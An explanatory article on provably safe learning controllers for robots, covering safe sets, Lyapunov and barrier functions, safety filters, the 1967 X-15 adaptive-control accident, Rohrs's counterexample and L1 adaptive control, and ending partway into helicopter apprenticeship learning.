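# Provably correct learning for robots that walk, fly and drive

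## What it means to prove a learning controller correct

Provably correct learning is a field between robotics, control theory and machine learning that deals with robots whose controllers change with data. A controller is the rule that turns a robot's measurements into commands for its motors. Engineers let it learn when they cannot write down a good rule in advance, for instance because nobody can exactly describe the air under a rotor or the grip of a foot on gravel. The robot learns from trials in the physical world, where a bad trial can break the robot or injure someone. Researchers therefore try to prove mathematically that the robot will not fall, crash or collide, either while its controller changes or afterwards.

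*Provably Correct Learning* was a March 2017 talk from a Berkeley laboratory. In it, Akametalu (2017) listed five settings in which robots learn: adaptive control (controllers that adjust their own parameters in operation), helicopter flight, autonomous driving, domestic robots and biped walking. He then asked what happens to safety, for which he also used the word "correctness". He answered "Asymptotically, Yes!" to the question of whether a robot can learn to fly from scratch, but added that it must avoid crashing first.

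### Learning in the limit

Many theorems about reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, are asymptotic. They establish that the controller's results approach the best possible ones as its experience grows without limit. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that such theorems usually rest on ergodicity, the assumption that from any state some course of action leads to any other. If that holds, every mistake is recoverable, and a learner can favour whatever it has tried least. It does not hold for a helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. In Markov chain terms the wreck is an absorbing state, one with no way out, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) lists such "fatal states" among the things that break ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how,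 unlike these algorithms, a human novice with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays so low that switching it off would still end in a safe landing.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this worry into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their learner approaches optimal performance, with probability 1, in every environment that has computable probabilities. "Optimal" means the best that is possible from the learner's present position, so a trapped learner counts as optimal if it does as well as the trap allows. Such a learner has to keep trying everything to be sure that it has missed nothing. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true environment earns near-maximal reward forever. It follows that every event either happens or moves permanently out of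 the learner's reach. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated", because a real machine that can no longer even destroy itself has lost most of its abilities.

The theorem concerns a learner that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, but a robot's designers can rule out many because they know roughly what gravity, mass and thrust do. Safety proofs for robots depend on that knowledge. Before such proofs existed, experimenters had to guard against accidents themselves. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe a pilot who could take over a learning helicopter at any time, an empty test track for a car that practised power slides, and a net around an aerobatic quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors). These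 precautions are hard to transfer to other robots and places, and handing control back to a pilot is a well-known cause of accidents.

### Obeying a rule now and obeying it for ever

A proof needs exact terms. The state x of a robot is the list of numbers that describe it at an instant, such as positions and velocities. Its dynamics are the rule by which the state changes from one time step to the next:

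xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here k counts the time steps, u is the command to the motors, and w is the disturbance, which covers wind, noise and model error. A policy π is a rule uₖ = π(xₖ) that gives the command for each state. In a learned policy, or learned controller, data determine at least part of that rule. The constraint set contains the states that do not count as failure, such as all states with an altitude above the floor.

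A robot in the constraint set is not necessarily safe, because it may already be unable to avoid leaving the set. Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. At 8 m from the wall it is still in the constraint set, and under full braking it stays there for another 1.1 seconds, then hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. No controller can prevent this collision, because the cart had to start braking at least two metres earlier.

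The safe set excludes such states because it contains only the states from which some control keeps the robot in the constraint set for all future time. For the cart, at distance s from the wall and moving towards it at speed v, these are the states with s ≥ v²/10. Proofs about following distance in traffic extend this formula to two moving cars. An invariant set is a set of states that the controlled robot never leaves once it is inside. Fisac and colleagues define the safe set as the largest part of the constraint set that some policy can make invariant despite every disturbance within an assumed limit, called the disturbance bound.

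The safe set depends on that bound. If the floor may be wet and the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 12.5 m, and a cart at 10 m/s that is 11 m from the wall no longer counts as safe. A designer who assumes large disturbances gets a small safe set and a robot with little room to learn, but if the designer assumes small ones and reality exceeds them, the proof no longer applies to the real robot. Measurements of the real motion may justify a tighter bound than the designer could safely assume without them.

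### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Control engineers often prove things about a robot's whole future without computing that future. They look for a function of the state with a property they can check one step at a time.

A Lyapunov function L resembles energy: it is zero at a target state x̄ and positive elsewhere, and it satisfies

L(xₖ₊₁) − L(xₖ) ≤ −α(‖xₖ − x̄‖)

where ‖xₖ − x̄‖ is the distance from the target and α is a function that is zero at zero and grows with distance. So L falls at every step until the robot reaches the target, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum until it hangs still. The starting states from which the robot provably returns to its target form the region of attraction. With a disturbance, the right-hand side gains a positive term that grows with the size of w, and the proof then shows only that the robot ends up near the target, at a distance that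 depends on how large the disturbances are.

Convergence does not guarantee safety, because a robot can hit a wall on the way to its target. To rule this out, one can look for a level c such that all states with L(x) ≤ c lie inside the constraint set. Since L never increases, a robot that starts in one of these states stays among them.

A barrier function b addresses the wall directly. It is non-negative on a set of safe states, and the controller must choose commands that satisfy

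b(f(xₖ, uₖ)) − b(xₖ) ≥ −α(b(xₖ)), with α(r) ≤ r

In words, b may shrink in one step by no more than its current value, so it cannot become negative, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. For the cart, we can use b = s − v²/10, the distance in metres that would be left between the cart and the wall after an emergency stop. In continuous time, the difference on the left becomes a rate of change. If b may fall at a rate of at most b per second, a cart moving at 10 m/s may coast but not accelerate when it is 20 m from the wall. At 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m it must brake as hard as it can.

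### Three kinds of safety filter

Both conditions are useful for learning controllers because neither depends on the learning algorithm. A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motors, passing safe commands and changing or replacing unsafe ones. Fisac and colleagues ask that such a filter work with any learning algorithm and interfere as little as possible. This is possible because a robot that moves continuously can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary. The learner can therefore issue any command inside the set, as long as the robot receives the right command at the boundary.

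The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of conference sessions on the subject and distinguishes three designs. They differ mainly in when the computer does the demanding calculations.

Filters based on reachability analysis do it in advance. For every state, the computer calculates a value V(x), the smallest margin to failure that the robot will ever have in a game where the controller maximizes that margin and the disturbance minimizes it. The safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. For the cart 8 m from the wall, V is −2 because the cart is two metres short of the distance it needs. The filter of Fisac and colleagues applies the learned command while V(x) > 0 and the safest available command otherwise. Looking up V in flight takes hardly any time, and the safe set is as large as the model allows. However, the standard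 method computes V on a grid over all states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. At 100 points per coordinate, the cart needs 10,000 points. A quadrotor whose state includes position, orientation and the rates of change of both has twelve coordinates and would need 10²⁴ points. The quadrotor model in Akametalu's talk had two coordinates, height and vertical speed.

A barrier filter looks for the command closest to the learned one that satisfies the barrier condition:

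minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

For many robots, in continuous time, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Finding a valid barrier function b, however, takes human ingenuity. School physics is enough for a cart, but the task is generally hard for a nonlinear robot, and Schoellig and colleagues note that no general automatic method exists. The function found usually certifies only part of the safe set, so it restricts the robot more than necessary.

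At each time step, the predictive filter plans a backup trajectory of T steps, without computing the safe set. The plan starts with a command as close as possible to the learned one, respects the constraints throughout, and ends in a small terminal set where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For the cart, the plan could end with it standing still short of the wall. For a car, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) suggests driving slowly in the middle of the lane. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, the robot can carry out the rest of the old one. The robot's own computer must solve an optimisation over T steps at every time step, and for nonlinear dynamics the problem is nonconvex, which makes it harder to solve dependably. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation,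 instead simulates one fixed backup policy and checks whether that policy would still keep the robot safe after the proposed command.

All three need f, the model of the dynamics. A filter can make any learned policy safe in the model, but whether the real robot is safe depends on how the proof accounts for model error.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues stress in their 2021 review, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. People use "safe" for claims of very different strength, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

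**A worst-case guarantee** means that the constraint holds at every moment for every disturbance inside a given bound. If the bound is right, the probability of failure is zero. Fisac and colleagues proved that the bound need not be right everywhere. Take the set of states with V(x) ≥ a, for some a ≥ 0. If the bound holds at the states where V(x) = a, the safest policy keeps the robot inside the set, whatever errors the model contains in the interior. Someone still has to know that the bound holds along that edge.

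**High-probability guarantees.** Koller and colleagues call a system δ-safe if

Pr[the state and the command satisfy their constraints at all times] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability in this guarantee is the probability that the constraint holds at all times. Brunke and colleagues also describe a weaker form, which requires only that the constraint hold with probability p at each separate step. Suppose a robot issues 100 commands a second and each step is safe with probability 0.99999, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through an hour without a violation is about 3 per cent. Moldovan and Abbeel raised a related objection to defining safety by lists of safe states when outcomes are random. In a small example of theirs, a policy that can return home with probability 0.8 shares an action with a policy that is certain to end in a trap. The action can't be classed as safe or unsafe on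 its own, because the danger depends on what the policy does afterwards and how often. They therefore call a policy safe if it gives the robot a sufficient probability of being able to return home when recalled. They show that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

The probability in such a guarantee usually comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Koller and colleagues use one to model the difference between the prior model and the real robot. They assume that this difference is smooth in a precise sense and that the designer knows a bound on its roughness. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true difference lies within a computable multiple of the model's uncertainty around the estimate, everywhere at once. The assumptions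 matter in practice. When Schoellig and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to a bumpy track with a gap in the measurements, models with the wrong settings were confident in wrong predictions.

**Asymptotic and average guarantees.** A controller may provably approach the best policy, or it may keep an expected total below a budget:

E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ D

where c measures violations and D is the allowance. This second form is common in reinforcement learning, and Brunke and colleagues put it in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where the method encourages constraint satisfaction without ensuring it. If c counts crashes and D is 0.01, a robot that crashes on one flight in a hundred meets the requirement. That may be acceptable for a toy.

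**Statistical evidence from operation.** This evidence comes from running the robot and counting failures, without a theorem about its dynamics. After n independent trials with no failures, a failure rate above roughly 3/n is implausible at 95 per cent confidence, so 1,000 flights without a failure support a rate below about 0.3 per cent. The evidence covers everything the robot encountered in the trials, including effects that no model contained. But it holds only for the conditions and the controller that were tested, and a controller that keeps learning will differ from the tested one.

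### During learning and after it

A proof about the finished controller does not establish that the robot was safe during training. Brunke and colleagues ask for safety in both phases. The final policy must be safe for a robot that works near people to be certified, and safety during learning prevents expensive hardware failures. A team that trains entirely in simulation can ignore the second requirement, but it then has to show that the simulator resembled the world closely enough.

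Model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the dynamics, has no guarantees of its own in either phase. Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic" in their overview table of methods. People use it anyway because, according to the same table, it requires little prior knowledge beyond a reward and a choice of states and actions. Methods higher in the table require more, such as a linear structure or a well-chosen kernel for a Gaussian process, but they guarantee stability or constraint satisfaction.

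A filter can supply what the learner lacks. Schoellig and colleagues show this on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to swing a pole upright and balance it. Their learner could push left, push right or do nothing, and during training it sometimes chose at random to discover better actions. They required the cart's position to stay between −1 and 2.4 and put a barrier filter between learner and cart from the start of training. The filtered learner kept the constraint and reached high rewards after fewer interactions than the unfiltered one. This was probably because an episode ended whenever the cart left its track, so the filter prevented many short, uninformative attempts. One exercise with two moving parts does not establish that safety speeds up learning in general, and an overly cautious filter could keep a learner from experience it needs. The result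 is still evidence that safety during training does not always slow learning. The filter also required knowledge that the learner did not have, because the barrier condition contains f.

The tutorial concentrates on controllers that learn from a fixed set of data before operation and on robots that can measure their full state. Schoellig and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how a controller can keep learning during operation without losing its guarantees. They also want theory that connects perception to control and theory for hybrid dynamics, in which smooth motion alternates with sudden jumps such as the impact of a foot on the ground.

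## Adaptive flight control and the X-15 accident

Adaptive control is the earliest form of learning inside a control loop. An ordinary autopilot compares the motion the pilot wants with the aircraft's actual motion, multiplies the difference by a fixed number called a gain, and moves the control surfaces by the result. An adaptive autopilot changes the gain in flight because the right value depends on the aircraft's dynamics, which vary with speed and altitude and which the designers do not know exactly.

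The US Air Force began to study such systems in 1956, and by 1958 tests on F-94 and F-101 fighters had convinced it that the systems were practical. The fighters covered too narrow a range of speeds and altitudes to test the idea fully, so the government turned to the X-15, a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at 45,000 feet. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the aircraft climbed as high as 354,200 feet with the adaptive system on board. Dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air that gives the control surfaces their force, ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot (about 90 kilopascals), so a tail movement that turned the aircraft sharply in dense air had hardly any effect at the top of the climb.

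### How the MH-96 set its gains

Only the third of the three X-15s carried the adaptive system, the MH-96 from Minneapolis-Honeywell. When the pilot moved the stick, a small electronic model computed how quickly an ideal aircraft would pitch or roll in response. The MH-96 then multiplied the difference between this ideal rate and the measured rate by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly.

A simplified calculation shows why a high gain was attractive. Let q_m be the ideal pitch rate, q the measured one, K the gain, and G the steady pitch rate that one degree of tail deflection produces. Then q = GK(q_m − q), which gives

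q = q_m · GK/(1 + GK)

If GK is 20, the aircraft reaches 95 per cent of the ideal rate. If the air thins and G halves, it still reaches 91 per cent. With enough gain, the aircraft feels nearly the same to the pilot everywhere, and the designers don't need accurate figures for its aerodynamics.

However, the tail and the aircraft take time to respond, so corrections arrive late. Above a certain gain, which NASA's engineers called critical, late corrections feed an oscillation that grows. The MH-96 used the start of this oscillation as its measurement. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. In their reconstruction of the system, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), write the signal that drove the gain as

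y = |filtered controller output| − k_set

where the filter passes only frequencies around 0.5 Hz, at which they expected instability to appear, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. A positive y lowers the gain and a negative y lets it rise.

The system first flew on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights. At most stages of a flight, pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft, and they rated it higher in thin air. During re-entry, it damped the aircraft's oscillations before the air grew dense. The fixed-gain system often left some of them for the pilot, who could easily make them worse by correcting at the wrong moment. The adaptive system also worked despite changes to the aircraft, including a half-inch layer of experimental heat shielding on one half of the horizontal tail.

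But the oscillation was an unreliable measure of how much gain the aircraft could tolerate. Slack in the mechanical linkages could absorb a small oscillation while the gain drifted above its critical value. The slack also delayed the fall in gain during re-entry, when the tail was rapidly regaining its effect. Conversely, the MH-96 registered turbulence, stick movements and electrical noise as oscillation and cut the gain. NASA described one case in which electrical noise degraded the system so much that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rocket thrusters that turned the aircraft in thin air.

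The tail's limited speed caused a further problem. Its two surfaces could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second, and they controlled both pitch and roll, moving together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. On two flights, pitch commands used up all the available movement, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, so it raised the gain further when it should have lowered it.

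### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight, carrying experiments that included a motor-driven probe in the right wingtip pod. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, electricity began to arc inside the probe's motor sixty seconds after release, at about 90,000 feet. The data reaching the ground immediately became erratic, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

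After 81 seconds Adams reported that the warning lights for his flight computer and instruments were on. Six seconds later he switched his main attitude indicator to a mode for precision pointing, which pilots used only occasionally, and took his altitude and speed readings from the system the lights had flagged. He then rocked the wings for an experiment, banked further than planned, and left the nose drifting slowly to the right. At 141 seconds he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, the automatic functions that suppress unwanted rotation. The aircraft reached its peak altitude at about 164 seconds. The flight controller put the peak at about 261,000 feet, while Dydek and colleagues put it at 266,000. In their reconstruction, the aircraft was by then pointing 15 degrees to the right of its path.

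At 178 seconds Adams took direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick. He did not correct the yaw, and his inputs suggest he was reading the pointing display as though it were in its normal mode. He left the MH-96 engaged, although procedure required him to disengage it. Ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape. The aircraft turned until it was descending sideways, and at 234 seconds, eight seconds after the arcing stopped, he radioed that he was in a spin.

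Twenty-nine seconds later, after three revolutions, the aircraft came out of the spin and went into an inverted dive at 45 degrees. According to Dydek and colleagues, it recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet and dived at Mach 4.7. Seven seconds into the dive, the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size, which drove the tail surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate. The aircraft experienced 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and it started to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began. Adams died. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was, as of 2014, the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

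### An adaptive law with a proof

The MH-96 came without a stability proof. In the following decades control theorists developed adaptive laws that have one, and a system with a single state is enough to show how the proof works. In continuous time, with a prime for the rate of change, let the plant (the system under control) be

x′ = ax + u

where a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the plant runs away from zero unless the controller stops it. The designer specifies the desired behaviour through a reference model, as the MH-96 did for pitch and roll:

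x_m′ = −a_m x_m + r, with a_m > 0

The control is u = −kx + r, where r is the pilot's command and k is an adjustable gain. The gain k* = a + a_m would make the plant behave exactly like the model, but the designer can't compute k* without knowing a.

Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

e′ = −a_m e − (k − k*)x

The first term shrinks the error and the second is the effect of the wrong gain. Now take a Lyapunov function that counts both the tracking error and the error in the gain:

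V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

where γ is a positive number. Its rate of change is

V′ = −a_m e² − (k − k*)xe + (k − k*)k′/γ

The two terms that contain the unknown k* cancel if the controller updates its gain by

k′ = γxe

which uses only quantities it can measure. What remains is V′ = −a_m e². So V never increases, and neither the tracking error nor the gain can grow without limit. The total of a_m e² over all future time also cannot exceed the initial value of V. If the command r is bounded, e changes at a bounded rate, so it cannot keep returning to large values in ever shorter spikes. It follows that e tends to zero, whatever a is. This last step is known as Barbalat's lemma.

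The gain need not reach k*. Once e is zero the update stops, whether or not the gain is right. Suppose that a = 1 and a_m = 2, so that k* = 3, and that the controller has to bring x from 1 to zero with r = 0, a model resting at zero and an initial gain of zero. In this case e = x, and the two equations imply that

γx² + (k − 1)²

stays constant throughout. With γ = 1 the constant is 2, so k ends at 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The controller has completed its task and has still not identified the plant. To make k converge to k* in general, the command has to keep moving the plant enough to reveal a, a condition called persistent excitation.

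The same constant shows that the error can grow before it vanishes. As k passes 1, x² reaches 1 + 1/γ. With γ = 1, the state peaks at 1.41. If the designer chooses a more cautious adaptation rate, γ = 0.01, it peaks at 10, ten times its starting value. An aircraft whose error grew this much could leave its constraint set before it achieved perfect tracking. With γ = 100, the peak is only 1.005, but k ends at about 11, well above the 3 that a fully informed designer would have chosen. A gain of 11 does no harm in this model, because any gain above 1 stabilises the plant. But a real aircraft has actuator delays and a frame that bends, so its gain can be too high.

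### How small unmodelled dynamics defeat the proof

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT built a counterexample out of this difference. The designer believes that the plant is x′ = −x + 2u. In reality the command passes through a fast intermediate stage, such as an actuator, whose output v reaches the plant instead:

x′ = −x + 2v
v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

The extra stage settles at v = u with a decay rate of 15 per second, against 1 per second for the plant, so an engineer might well leave it out of the model. With feedback u = −kx, the simplified plant is stable for every positive gain k. The Routh criterion, a standard test on the coefficients of the combined equations, shows that the full plant is stable only while k is below about 17, a limit that the adaptive law does not take into account.

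The gain can exceed this limit in two ways. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the extra stage and the plant together delay the response by half a cycle, so x moves in the opposite direction to the command. If the command contains enough of this frequency, the product xe no longer indicates which way the gain should change, and the update can increase the gain until the loop is unstable. Arguably, no sensible designer would ask the plant to follow such a fast signal.

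A small persistent disturbance can also make the system unstable. In the task of holding x at zero, sensor noise n means that the controller measures y = x + n, so its update becomes k′ = γy². This is never negative, so the gain k keeps rising as long as the noise lasts. The system looks well behaved for a long time, because a higher gain at first holds the plant more tightly, but it starts to oscillate when k crosses the limit. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on the adaptive algorithms of the time in practice, since every real plant has some unmodelled dynamics and some disturbance.

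Theorists responded with changes to the update law. The simplest is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small enough for noise to explain it. Another puts a leak in the gain:

k′ = γ(xe − σk), with σ > 0

The leak keeps pulling k back towards zero, which counters the steady drift. The earlier calculation then gives

V′ ≤ −a_m e² − σ(k − k*)²/2 + σk*²/2

The last term is positive, so the proof now shows only that the error ends up near zero. The designer gives up exact tracking in the ideal case to keep the gain bounded when there is a disturbance. A third change sets a maximum for the gain. On the plant of Rohrs and colleagues, a maximum of 10 would keep k well below 17, but choosing that maximum requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out.

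The MH-96 had no theory of tracking, but it searched in flight for the limit on gain that the Lyapunov proof ignores. Play in its linkages and saturation of its electronics kept it from detecting that limit.

### The "provably correct" X-15

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues studied how the X-15 would have flown with an adaptive controller based on theory developed after the accident. They simulated the aircraft's nonlinear motion in six degrees of freedom, using aerodynamic data from flights, wind tunnels and calculations. A separate, slower controller for altitude and speed stood in for the pilot. In simulations of the reconstructed MH-96 without a failure, altitude errors generally stayed below 1 per cent of the peak altitude and speed errors below 3 per cent of the top speed.

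They then modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the simulation. The heading drifted and paused at around 15 degrees, much as on the real flight. Near its peak altitude the simulated aircraft left the planned trajectory and dived in a spin, and the gain system went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the reported excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, the latter probably because Adams had used recovery techniques that the simulated controller lacked.

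The new design starts from a conventional controller with gains calculated at ten points along the planned trajectory. An adaptive part adds a correction, and the reference model is the motion that the conventional controller would produce on an undamaged aircraft. For one operating point, the assumed dynamics are

x′ = Ax + BΛu + d

where x now contains several states and A and B are known matrices. The vector d is a constant offset, and Λ is an unknown matrix that describes how much effect each control surface has left. The command u cannot exceed a known maximum deflection. The controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from surfaces that have reached this maximum and adapts only to the rest. Otherwise it would keep adjusting its parameters in response to an error that no parameter could correct. A further term pulls the parameters back when they exceed a preset size, as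 in the bounded-gain repair above.

In the simulated failure, the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as it did without a failure, although the damaged surface could supply only the equivalent of 6 degrees of deflection instead of 30. The controller worked at or near its limits for long periods. Dydek and colleagues concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights, "without a single exception", would have been safe with such a controller.

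That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The stability analysis linearises the dynamics around the planned trajectory, so it applies only to flight near that path, not to an aircraft already in a spin. The model neglects sensor dynamics. It limits how far the control surfaces can move but not how fast, even though the real surfaces were moving at their maximum rate in the final limit cycle. The designers also chose the adaptation rates by an empirical formula.

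A year before the paper, its first author had been more cautious about the theory. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) identified the main practical obstacle to adaptive flight control as engineers' inability to prove adequate margins against time delays, unmodelled dynamics and disturbances. The usual margins apply to linear controllers, and an adaptive controller is nonlinear while its gains are changing. The thesis proposed numerical margins for that phase and calculated, among other things, how much the airframe could bend before the controller could no longer tolerate it. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same three researchers as the earlier paper, described the design as "Lyapunov-stability-based", which is a more exact term for what they had proved.

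### What brought the aircraft down

Dydek and colleagues presented the crash as an example of what can happen when an adaptive controller has no stability proof. In a later NASA review, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) began with the electrical system, the instruments and the people. They used reconstructed flight data and simulations of the MH-96, whereas Dydek and colleagues had worked largely from the radio transcript because they had no flight recordings. Orr and colleagues found that electrical, flight-control and instrument failures affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions.

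NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* (2015) explains that the probe's motor was an ordinary commercial part with a high-voltage component, and that its designers did not know it would arc in thin air. Management had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment that it considered not critical to flight. Orr attributed this to complacency after years of successful flights, during which people came to treat an experimental aircraft as an operational one.

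According to the timeline of Barshi and colleagues, Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance and probably could not recognise the problem. His thrusters worked only intermittently, possibly because the MH-96 used the gain to control when they engaged automatically, and electrical noise lowered the gain. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground had aborted it when the signs of malfunction were clear.

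The original accident board suspected that Adams had vertigo, and Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for the condition. Barshi and colleagues doubt this explanation. They found no evidence that disorientation impaired his flying during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres, and they put more weight on his extreme workload and on an instrument whose needles meant different things in different modes.

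Barshi and colleagues still list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, and they say that the loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. They write that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the system. NASA's 1971 report gave a similar account of the last seconds, in which saturation in one axis left the other without control and the motions that followed the spin continued until the structure failed.

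The two accounts therefore differ mainly over the three minutes before the spin. The sequence Dydek and colleagues propose must begin with a lasting loss of tail effectiveness. In the later timeline, a temporary electrical disturbance corrupted instruments and interrupted control, and neither Adams nor the ground corrected the yaw error that followed. The later timeline is better supported because it draws on the telemetry and explains the pilot's actions. A provably stable adaptive law might have prevented the final limit cycle, but it could not have corrected the misreading of an instrument. Its proof also assumes reliable measurements, which the aircraft may not have had after the electrical disturbance.

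### L1 adaptive control

Engineers continued to develop adaptive control for flight after the accident. In 2015, NASA's planned adaptive system for the Space Launch System rocket used concepts from the X-15. Much theoretical work addressed the dilemma in the scalar example, where slow adaptation allows a large transient and fast adaptation can produce a dangerously high gain.

L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, addresses this by separating the speed of learning from the speed of the control response. For the scalar plant, write

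x′ = −a_m x + u + h

where h = (a + a_m)x stands for everything that the desired model leaves out. A predictor runs alongside the plant with an estimate of h, and the controller corrects the estimate very quickly whenever prediction and measurement disagree. It then passes the estimate through a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, and subtracts only the filtered part from its command. Fast estimation no longer has to mean fast motion of the actuators, where unmodelled dynamics do their damage.

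The filter has to be fast enough for the uncertainty. Let L be a known upper limit on |a + a_m|, and let G be the response of the plant's state to the part of h that the filter fails to cancel. The stability condition is

‖G‖₁ L < 1

where ‖G‖₁, the L1 norm that gives the method its name, is the total area under the absolute value of G's response to a brief impulse. With a_m = 2 and a simple filter with a bandwidth of 5 radians per second, the norm is about 0.22 and the condition allows L up to 4.6. This covers the earlier example, where a + a_m = 3. A bandwidth of 20 radians per second allows L up to about 12.9, but it also sends faster commands to the actuators, and at 16.1 radians per second the plant of Rohrs and colleagues already responds in reverse. The designer has to choose a compromise before the flight.

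When the condition holds, the theory limits how far the real motion can stray from that of an ideal filtered system at every moment, including during the transient. Faster estimation tightens this bound. Annaswamy and other critics argued in 2014 that the method is essentially a standard adaptive controller with a filter in front of its input, and that the filter gives up the exact tracking that the Lyapunov law achieves. For a robot that must stay inside a constraint set, a known limit on the transient may matter more than exact tracking.

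The method also suits policies that are already trained. In 2022 Cheng, Hovakimyan and colleagues added an L1 controller to reinforcement learning policies without retraining them. The policy issues its usual command, and the L1 controller estimates how the robot's motion differs from the nominal dynamics and adds a filtered correction. This correction can directly compensate only for disturbances that the motors can counteract. Its guarantee concerns how closely the robot follows the nominal motion, so if the policy would crash the nominal aircraft, a perfect correction would crash the real one too. Another approach adapts the weights on features that a neural network has learned from flight data.

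## Helicopter aerobatics learned from a human pilot

Engineers who wanted a helicopter to flip in mid-air lacked an accurate enough model and an exact description of the flip, whereas the designers of adaptive controllers for the X-15 had aerodynamic data and a planned trajectory to start from. A group at Stanford University obtained both the model and the description from a human pilot. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the complete method, in which the controller learns from an expert's demonstrations.

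### Why random exploration destroys a helicopter

A model helicopter has four controls. The collective changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together, which changes the thrust. Two cyclic controls vary the blade angle during each revolution, which tilts the helicopter forwards, backwards or sideways. The fourth control uses the tail rotor to turn the helicopter about its vertical axis. Because the main rotor pushes only along its own axis, a helicopter that has drifted left has to roll before it can move back. The controls also interact, so the same collective setting gives more lift in forward flight than in a hover. Helicopters are highly unstable at low speed, where pilots perform many aerobatic manoeuvres.

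According to Abbeel and colleagues, no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions. Their own model used twelve numbers for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, but left out the air that the rotor had already set in motion, which strongly affects the forces on the helicopter. The model worked well near level flight, but in some aggressive manoeuvres its error in vertical acceleration reached 3 g.

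A learner could try to fill such gaps by exploring. Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm (2002) steers a system towards states whose behaviour the learner cannot yet predict. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) considered this impractical for a helicopter because many of those states lead to a crash. Their project's first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the aircraft's limits. He or she moved the sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

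### Learned hovering and inverted flight

Earlier researchers had explored only within a model. In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) adjusted a controller's parameters to improve its results while allowing for errors in the model, and their helicopter hovered. In *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Jordan and colleagues (2003) added several manoeuvres from a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. A year later, Ng, Coates and colleagues achieved sustained upside-down flight in *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning*.

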